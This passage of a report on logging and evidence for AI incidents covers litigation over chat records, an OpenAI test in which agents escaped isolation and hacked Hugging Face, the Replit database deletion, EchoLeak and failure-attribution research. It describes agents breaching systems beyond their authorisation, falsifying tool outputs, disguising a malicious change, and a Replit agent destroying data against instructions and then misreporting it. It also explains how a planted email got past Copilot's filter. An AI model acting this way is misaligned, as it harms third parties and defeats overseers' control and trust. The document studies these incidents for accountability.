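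In *Concord v. Anthropic* (December 2025), music publishers had investigated what Anthropic's model would produce and planned to have their investigators testify. The court held that the publishers had given up protection for the prompts and outputs from after they filed suit. It did not order them to produce the earlier ones, because Anthropic could question the witnesses using the statistics from that investigation. In the New York litigation, OpenAI has likewise asked for the prompts behind the examples of copying in the Times's complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

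Suppose the manufacturer's engineer reruns the hinge order 50 times and finds that the agent confuses boxes and units in three of the runs. If the company tells a court about those three, it will probably have to disclose the other 47 as well, with the prompts and settings for each. Tests that the engineer runs as ordinary maintenance may not be protected from disclosure at all. In October 2025 the New York court ruled that a company lawyer's alleged request for a spreadsheet of OpenAI employees' prompts was not enough to make the spreadsheet privileged.

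### Transcripts in injury and death suits

People who say ChatGPT injured them, and the families of people who died, depend on transcripts even more than the publishers do. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI as *In re: ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to Austin's summary, the plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts because its designers had optimised it to please users. The plaintiffs are likely to ask for internal safety tests and product plans as well as chats.

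An early dispute was over whether a transcript was complete. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and quoted them in their complaint. OpenAI responded that November that they had quoted selectively, and it filed fuller transcripts with the court under seal. Both sides had a copy, so the judge can compare them. If the teenager had deleted the chats, his parents might not have known there were any to request.

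People other than the user have more difficulty getting records. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT that, according to her estate, fed his delusions about her. The estate had some of these conversations because he had posted videos of them online, but its lawsuit alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history. A supplier or customer harmed by a company's agent would be in a similar position, since it has no account with the developer and may see only the agent's final message.

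A complete transcript can show what ChatGPT wrote, but the plaintiffs in these cases also have to prove that a defect in its design was responsible. Austin notes that it is hard to identify why a language model gave a specific response. To test a theory about the design, experts would want to run the original system with and without the suspected feature, which may require OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

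Timing is a further obstacle. OpenAI said in the New York litigation that it keeps chats marked for deletion for 30 days, so a family that first hears of a deleted conversation two months after a death would normally be too late. Chats deleted between May and September 2025 may be an exception because of the copyright order, but OpenAI set them aside for a different lawsuit, and it is uncertain whether an injured person could obtain them.

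In the New York and Alabama disputes over lost logs, the duty to preserve already existed when the records disappeared. A family or supplier that discovers the harm after the logs have expired has a harder case, because it must first persuade a judge that the company should have expected a claim while it still had the logs. An earlier complaint about the same type of harm, even from someone else, might help.

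## What investigators of real agent incidents could see

Most disputes that have reached judges concern chats. The fullest evidence about agents that act through tools comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on these models got out, exchanged messages with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find ways of passing the test. OpenAI held almost every type of record an investigator could want, because it was both the developer and the operator, but it still needed more than a week to learn what its agents had done.

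### The records on each side

Hugging Face, the victim, got its first warning of the attack from its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real security signals from everyday noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then used AI agents to work out the order of events from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which quotes the company's later account, counts about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed them from the attacking agents' logs on a code sandbox, apparently the rented cloud machine from which the agents had launched the attack. If so, much of the victim's evidence came from a machine that neither company ran.

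Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked tasks involving malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then switched to GLM, a family of Chinese models with downloadable weights.

OpenAI could look at the same events from the inside. Its technical report of August 26 lists dozens of events from April 20 to July 20, timed to the minute. The report draws on transcripts of the agents' work, server and network records, security alerts and the contents of an internal software server that the agents had turned into a message board.

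| Record | Who held or recovered it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts with reasoning traces | OpenAI | What each agent did and the reasons it wrote down |
| The agents' message board | OpenAI | How agents shared findings and divided the work |
| Server logs and security alerts | OpenAI | When agents reached the internet and when staff received warnings |
| Security signals from its own systems | Hugging Face | Which systems and data the agents reached |
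| Agents' logs on the outside sandbox | Hugging Face | Commands the agents sent during the attack |
| Files in an account on an outside storage service | OpenAI | Stolen credentials |

Hugging Face could tell from its records what the attacker had done, but not who it was. When the company disclosed the attack on July 16, it blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

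OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on July 20. While looking into an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored on the outside account, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's software server and the same storage account. Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, called this his favourite detail of the story.

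Neither company could have proved the connection as well on its own. Hugging Face had traces of an attack and a server name that it had not publicly linked to anyone. OpenAI had credentials that its agents had collected, but it needed Hugging Face to confirm that an attacker had used them.

### Eight days to detection

The first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led it to discover the incident at 12:03 on July 19, more than eight days after the leak. The alert was for different activity, by agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the incident.

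Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the tests and advised that they need not stop |
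| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the software server | Took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests within six hours |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the message board's significance in early July. It has since begun monitoring reasoning traces, and estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The transcripts already contained the evidence, but a rule that only required OpenAI to keep them would not have made anyone read them in time.

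Keeping these records helped afterwards. The earliest event in OpenAI's table took place 90 days before the July 19 alert, and the first message between agents dates from May 12. If OpenAI had deleted the records after 30 days, the usual period for API prompts, it would have had nothing from before June 19. It could still have described the attack, but probably not how the agents' behaviour developed over the preceding weeks.

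OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, on a set of stored transcripts from the incident. This safeguard had been missing during the incident, and OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. An operator that logged only tool names and results could not run this test properly, because the reviewing model would lack the context.

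Repairing machines can conflict with preserving evidence. On July 5, before anyone knew the server would matter to another company, OpenAI preserved the server's storage and then brought up a fresh installation. After July 19, OpenAI reimaged compromised machines, overwriting their disks with a clean copy, and rebuilt a whole cluster. OpenAI describes preserving the files on the outside account but does not mention copying those machines' disks first.

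### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the only outside investigation with access to OpenAI's transcripts that has produced a public report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined as a METR contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

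They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To test how complete the set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI found six in a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and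 traced a quarter of them.

For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, similar to one the investigators had proposed, which found every transcript from the test that mentioned the message board's address. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author, but could not trace the remaining one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the share traceable to an exact action could be anywhere from 86% to 97%, by a standard calculation.

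The test worked because the message board was a second record of the same events. The news publishers' objection to a sample filtered by OpenAI's own search applies here too, because the company's first search missed about 70% of the activity. A search can miss activity without anyone acting in bad faith, because people who choose search terms early in an investigation do not yet know what happened. A court or investigator who receives a selection of agent logs should therefore ask for something to compare it with.

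In the larger set, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified some recorded tool outputs, apparently as small tests. OpenAI reports, however, that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

Even these transcripts contained only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the limits of time and computing power. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance in a reply from a website, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 11:00 at step 160, they would date step 130 to 10:30. That estimate would be wrong if one command between steps 100 and 130 had taken 50 minutes.

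The method seems to have worked well. The investigators date the agents' discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on July 10 (09:41 in OpenAI's table), the first data leak to about 04:40 on July 11 (04:38), and the first commands on a Hugging Face server to about 16:00 that day (16:07). Their times are not fully independent of OpenAI's, because they took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. They would not have needed this method if each tool call had been recorded with a timestamp.

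### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A transcript of just one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 had been that short, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents searched the whole set twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They rated the passages they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three humans checked selected passages.

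The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, which it labelled "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators ordered a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

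Hugging Face's records would have contained the harmless label, while OpenAI's transcript showed the purpose behind it. An investigator who relied on the label or the AI-written summary would have misjudged the event. The investigators also said they noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but could not rule it out.

Reasoning traces let investigators answer questions that they could not answer from server logs. They found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server" and then noted that this excluded Hugging Face. Very few agents stopped for this reason. The agents had therefore not simply mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test. This affects the choice of remedy, because clearer instructions would do little for an agent that already understands the limits and ignores them.

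The traces also suggested that many of the agents were not mainly trying to steal the answers. An analysis agent sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check this classification carefully, and the two aims were often hard to separate. In controlled tests, reasoning traces have also sometimes misrepresented the process behind an action.

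Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and are less confident in them than they would be for an incident that people could investigate by hand. They are most confident about the broad sequence of events and the scale, with about 1,200 agents using the message board and about 700 joining the attack. They are less sure about individual anecdotes and about claims that something never happened. They could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, though they suspect an external process. The logs of whatever software starts and stops the tests might contain the explanation.

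Investigators could not replay the incident, even on OpenAI's premises. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. Isolating a dangerous model is sensible and preserves the weights for later, but in the meantime nobody could test, for instance, whether the same agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had never found the message board.

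### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved, the sequence of events and the agents' reasoning. Six resembled questions the investigators had earlier published for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated.

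The transcripts also covered a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to July 13 only. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI set the range at June 26 to July 13, but they saw only one transcript from before July 7. They accepted OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. They also relied on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had.

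OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld figures that it considered intellectual property. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but outside readers cannot verify this.

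Because access was voluntary, the investigators did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They write that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, with a law to compel it after sufficiently serious incidents.

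That criticism is fair about the scope, which excluded the questions a regulator would most want answered, such as why staff let the tests continue after June 27. But the investigators had unusually good access to transcripts, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out.

### What the attorneys general demanded

State officials looking into the same incident had legal powers but could not see the records. On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material and warned that failure to do so "could result in spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue". The letter came 13 days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role. OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence had probably begun by then, since a company can expect a claim after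 announcing that its agents broke into another firm.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* requires OpenAI to answer 16 requests about the intrusion and the tests that led to it, the staff involved, how OpenAI found out about it, its safety measures, the unreleased model, employees' concerns about testing, the losses people suffered, and similar incidents. OpenAI must not destroy relevant documents and must report any loss of them immediately. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, and when, how and why.

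This last instruction could be more useful than a general warning about sanctions because it requires the company to account for gaps in its records, which an opponent in a lawsuit usually has to discover first. But it applies only to documents that once existed, so OpenAI would not have to explain why its transcripts had no times for individual actions.

The officials' requests overlap only partly with the records behind the technical reports.

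| Record in the technical reports | Closest category in the letter and subpoena |
|---|---|
| Transcripts and reasoning traces | Everything relating to the intrusion or the tests; neither names them |
| Message board | The same, and notes that an agent left for future versions of itself |
| Security alerts and responders' decisions | Material on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion |
| The unreleased model | All materials relating to the model; access to run it is not mentioned |
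| Hugging Face's logs | Only copies that OpenAI has |

The broad wording should capture almost everything OpenAI holds, but it also shows how little outsiders knew. The officials took the phrase about notes for future versions from a Reuters report, and neither document mentions the message board, which OpenAI first described publicly on August 5. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, six of Alabama's 16 requests repeat the wording of the earlier letter almost exactly. People who do not know what logs a company keeps will naturally make broad requests, but these leave the company to interpret them. A request for "all transcripts from the test, with reasoning traces, tool outputs and timestamps" would be harder to misread.

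In other respects the officials asked for more than the technical investigators did. They wanted internal complaints, safety policies and the names of employees who had raised concerns. Such records could show whether managers knew about the danger, which agent transcripts cannot. Both kinds of evidence belong in a liability case, because the transcripts can show that agents had been using message boards since May, and staff emails can show who had learned of it.

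Alabama's technical instructions were written for office documents. Unless the parties agree otherwise, OpenAI must supply letter-sized page images and searchable text on a CD-ROM, DVD or hard drive. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would fill about two million pages at 500 words a page. Page images would not help investigators search the logs or sort them by time, so both sides would have good reason to choose another format.

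OpenAI may also withhold some of its own analysis. Its report describes CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped validate key findings, as one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI could therefore argue that CrowdStrike's working papers are confidential, but that would not protect the underlying logs. Alabama requires the company to list everything it withholds as privileged.

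California began its own formal investigation in September. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, and that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up its own inquiry. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI must now account for an actual lawsuit over the incident when it decides which records to keep.

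### Replit and the agent's own account

Outsiders had much less information after an incident at Replit, a company whose coding agent builds and runs software for customers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was creating an application with the agent and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted his live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did so using Replit's rollback function.

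When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated as if it were a confession. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible answer from the conversation and has no separate recording of its own processing to draw on.

Lemkin could press a button to check the statement about restoring the data. Checking the explanation would have required the exact command the agent sent, the database's log and the full input the model received just before. If Lemkin's instruction was missing from that input, for example because the conversation had grown too long, the fault would lie in Replit's scaffolding. If the instruction was there, investigators would want the reasoning trace to see whether the agent had taken it into account.

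The public evidence consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, along with statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Masad apologised, promised a review and announced that Replit would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Separating them was a reasonable fix whatever the cause, since it would keep the agent from reaching live data during testing. But it does not settle who would have been liable if the rollback had failed. Replit could have argued that Lemkin gave an experimental tool too much access, and he would have needed Replit's logs to answer.

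If the furniture manufacturer's purchasing manager asks her agent why it ordered 48,000 hinges, she should save the answer but not treat it as a finding. Asking can also damage the evidence if the agent stores the exchange in memory and uses it in later runs.

### EchoLeak and the missing prompts

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs published details of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the recipient clicking on anything. The email's instructions were worded as if for a human reader, which helped them get past a filter meant to catch commands aimed at AI. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

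The advisories described the attack's route well, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or had recognised them and complied anyway. A developer would address the first fault by marking more clearly which text comes from the user, and the second by training the model to refuse. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could tell a similar pair of explanations apart because they had the reasoning traces.

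A customer could not have settled the question from its own audit entries, because they don't include the text of the messages. Microsoft was better placed to recover the intermediate prompts, but had no duty to publish them. Withholding some details may be reasonable, since a full record of a successful attack can help others copy it. Giving an outside investigator confidential access would avoid that problem.

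### How far these cases generalise

Three cases are too few to show how often investigators find the records they need. They are also unrepresentative, because each became public through someone able and willing to publicise it: a technology company with its own security staff, a team of professional researchers, and an investor with a large online following. A small business that loses money through an agent's mistake may never find out that an agent was involved.

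OpenAI was also unusual in running the agents on its own models and servers, so no contract or retention policy limited its access to the evidence. If the furniture manufacturer's agent had broken into the supplier's systems, investigators would probably have had to ask the developer for the full reasoning trace.

The investigation used $400,000 of model access, which is several times the value of the hinge order but about $300 per transcript, including repeated searches and abandoned experiments. An operator with a single night's session to examine could afford that if it had saved the session.

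## Experiments on reconstructing an agent's behaviour from records

A complete log often leaves the cause of a failure in doubt. In controlled tests, experts who read the whole record of a failed run frequently disagree about which step went wrong, and analysis software makes many mistakes. Replaying the run can help narrow down the cause, but the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Reasoning traces sometimes leave out what influenced the model. The tests also indicate that the full input to each model call is among the most useful records.

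### What counts as the faulty step

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with logs of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and a method scores a point when its answer matches theirs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

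In the hinge case, the decisive step is probably the order. The agent was right to change the contract entry to €20 per box, and it could still have ordered 480 boxes afterwards. But the failure may have started earlier, for example when the scaffolding cut the words "box of ten" from the database's reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this starting point, the origin, from the decisive step. Of the 95 failed runs it analyses, 40 (42%) originated in a decision, so a log of decisions alone would miss the origin of most of the failures.

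*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent that checks its work misses it, the paper attributes the failure to the checker. If the manufacturer had a second agent that approved large orders, this definition would make the approving agent responsible, although the purchasing agent chose the quantity. A court need not follow this reasoning, since the law can treat several errors as causes of the same loss. An expert witness who names a faulty step should therefore say which definition they used.

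Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents. After each change an agent made to a database, they checked whether the correct actions could still have achieved the goal. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained a change that ruled out success. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and the benchmark's label marks where it stopped. Across agents and test sets, the share of failures with a verifiable decisive step ranged from 0% to 87.4%.

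A failure like the hinge order is easier to locate because the supplier's refusal to cancel made one action irreversible. But if an agent fails to renew an insurance policy, no single log entry shows the error. Investigators would need its instructions and a record of everything it did until the policy lapsed.

### How far experts agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Three annotators labelled each run for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026). *TrajAudit* (2026) compares two annotators who looked for the earliest decisive error in coding runs.

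| Study | What annotators had to identify | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Critical step in customer-service runs | 0.91 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Critical step in long coding runs | 0.67 |
| *TrajAudit* | Earliest decisive error in coding runs | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | Responsible component | 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues | Decisive step | 0.64 |

Agreement was much lower when experts could mark as many steps as they liked. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) reports a study in which three experts examined 289 logs without guidance on what a correct run should look like. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as causing the failure, all three marked 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The paper argues that several explanations can be valid at once. For instance, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts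 an agent that starts by writing code.

These studies reached different results partly because they used different tasks. People have less room to disagree when they look for one decisive step under a strict definition than when they list every fault. But an investigator of a real incident starts with something closer to the second task, and opposing parties will each prefer a different definition.

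In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) also labelled every error they could find, 841 in 148 logs. Reviewers changed the labels on only about 5% of the entries they checked. This may overstate agreement, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's label is more likely to settle on it than someone who reads the log afresh. Labelling and checking each log took about two hours. In a €96,000 dispute, the parties could easily afford three independent readings of the night's log, and a court would learn more from how far these agreed than from one expert's confidence.

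### How well software finds the fault

TRAIL was very hard for the models of 2025. To be correct, a model had to identify both the location and the type of the errors. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks. Some logs were too long for the models to read in one go.

Results on Who&When have improved considerably since then. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, first works out which steps used information from earlier ones. It then traces how suspicious steps affected later work and asks a language model to choose the decisive error. In one run, a web-browsing agent found a complete table of film rankings, but a second agent left out one film when comparing the rankings. DeFA correctly traced the failure to the comparison rather than the search. In the hinge case, DeFA could help show which step omitted the words "box of ten".

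| Test set | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | A 2025 model that reads the whole log at once | 51–54% | 13% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

*Who&When Pro* solves the labelling problem by creating failures on purpose. Each of its 12,326 runs repeats the start of a successful run exactly before a fault is inserted, so the researchers know where the failure began. These faults may be easier to find than natural ones. When Deng and colleagues gave a model the whole log with a simple prompt, it found the right step in 69.7% of these runs but only 17.9% of the Who&When runs. Unreliable human labels could also explain part of that gap.

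Even on the artificial faults, DeFA identified the type of error only 41% of the time. Knowing only where the error occurred can help a company a lot in fixing its agent. A court may also need to know whether the agent invented a quantity or filled in the order form incorrectly, because that may decide whether the developer or the operator is liable.

High accuracy can also be misleading. On several of the test sets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, without any reading of the logs. If a party presents an analysis tool as 90% accurate, the opposing party should ask how accurate that rule would have been on the same logs.

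### What an incomplete log loses

Chen and colleagues measured how missing parts of the record affect software that looks for the fault in a failed run. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with the full text that went into each model call, and then withheld some of the information from the software.

| Records available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
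| No settings, prompts or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to model calls | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

These figures come from models that are now about a year old, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages. Without the inputs, the software has a record of what an agent wrote but not of what it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to attribute reliably. They also note that some logs in that benchmark include fragments of reasoning, but these do not make up for the missing inputs. An operator with limited storage should therefore prioritise saving the full input to each call over saving extra commentary from the agent.

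Records from the beginning of a session deserve the same protection as those from the end. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, the software found only 8% of the faults in the first third of a run but 52% of those in the last third. Early planning mistakes often become visible much later. A log that overwrites its oldest entries could lose the purchasing manager's instruction while keeping twenty routine database queries.

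Developers could also record a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each step. Naagarajan and Streif used them to detect failed runs without reading the text. Given a failed run and a successful one, their method ranked the failed run as more suspicious about 79% of the time, compared with 64% when ranking by the length of the log. This could help an operator decide which runs to review, but it doesn't explain what went wrong, and an operator that uses a hosted model normally cannot see the activations. For investigating a known incident, activations are much less useful than the inputs.

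### Why a replay can differ

At temperature zero, a model always chooses the token it rates as most probable, so the same input should produce the same output. In practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

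The differences start with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then builds on a different text.

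The batch size affects the output, and a customer cannot control it because it depends on how busy the server is. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of chips also affect the output. In models that reason at length, small early differences can grow into entirely different chains of thought. In an agent, one changed word in a search query can also lead it to different documents.

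Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the first version of the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. The company had done little to optimise the fix, so the slowdown could shrink. The answers are still identical only on the same hardware and software versions.

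The large commercial services have not generally guaranteed identical outputs. OpenAI has described its seed setting as a best effort, and Anthropic's documentation has warned that outputs can vary even at temperature zero. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use the fix, but it has to do so before the incident. If the operator turns it on only for the investigation, replays at temperature zero will all produce the same answer, but that answer may differ from the one the model gave during the incident. The saved output is therefore the best evidence of what the model wrote.

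### One replay and a hundred

Suppose the manufacturer saved the full input to the call that placed the hinge order, the developer still has the same model version, and an engineer submits the input again. If the model orders 4,800 boxes again, the replay proves that the model can make this error from that input alone, without a hacker or a corrupted database at the time of the call. If the model orders 480, the replay proves very little.

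If the engineer runs the call 100 times and the error recurs in 12 runs, the estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% range of about 7% to 20%. The ranges below use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Runs with the error | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0–79% |
| 1 of 1 | 21–100% |
| 0 of 100 | 0–4% |
| 12 of 100 | 7–20% |
| 120 of 1,000 | 10–14% |

If the true error rate is 12%, a single replay has an 88% chance of missing the error. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.88ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at 24 runs. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the engineer would need about 3,000 runs to reach the same chance. If a developer reruns an incident five times and finds no fault, that is therefore very weak evidence that no fault exists.

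These calculations assume that the runs are independent and use the original settings. The operator should therefore save the temperature, the exact model version and the list of tools along with the input. It has much less reason to record batch sizes, because investigators can estimate the error rate from many runs without reproducing the original run exactly.

Repeating the whole night is harder than repeating one call. If the agent emails the supplier a question it did not ask the first time, the log contains no reply, so the engineer has to simulate the supplier, and the simulation can affect the result. Naagarajan and Streif found that replacing the model that played the customer lowered one text-based detector's score from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the inputs to every call were saved, the engineer can instead start the replay just before the suspected error.

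In Chen and colleagues' tests, complete records improved results more than replay did. Adding the inputs to an otherwise complete log raised the share of cases in which their software found the right step from 19% to 30%. Letting the software also rerun the system from a suspected step raised it to 33%. Their method tried only simple changes to single steps, so more thorough experiments might improve results further.

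### From an error rate to a cause

The 12% is how often the same input leads to the same error, not the probability that the agent caused the loss. The order log already proves that the agent ordered 4,800 boxes, and would do so even if the error occurred once in a million runs. To learn why the error occurs, the engineer has to change one thing and compare the results.

Suppose the words "box of ten" were missing from the input. The engineer restores them and runs the call another 100 times, and the error occurs once. If the words made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in only about one of 400 such comparisons. The share of the original errors that the missing words explain is roughly

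(12 − 1) / 12 ≈ 92%.

This assumes that restoring the words never causes new errors. In a civil case the manufacturer normally has to show that a cause was more likely than not, which here means a share above 50%, so the corrected input would have to reduce the errors from 12 to fewer than six. If the engineer still saw eight errors after restoring the words, the share would be only a third, and the drop could easily be due to chance. Some American courts apply similar reasoning to toxic substances, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

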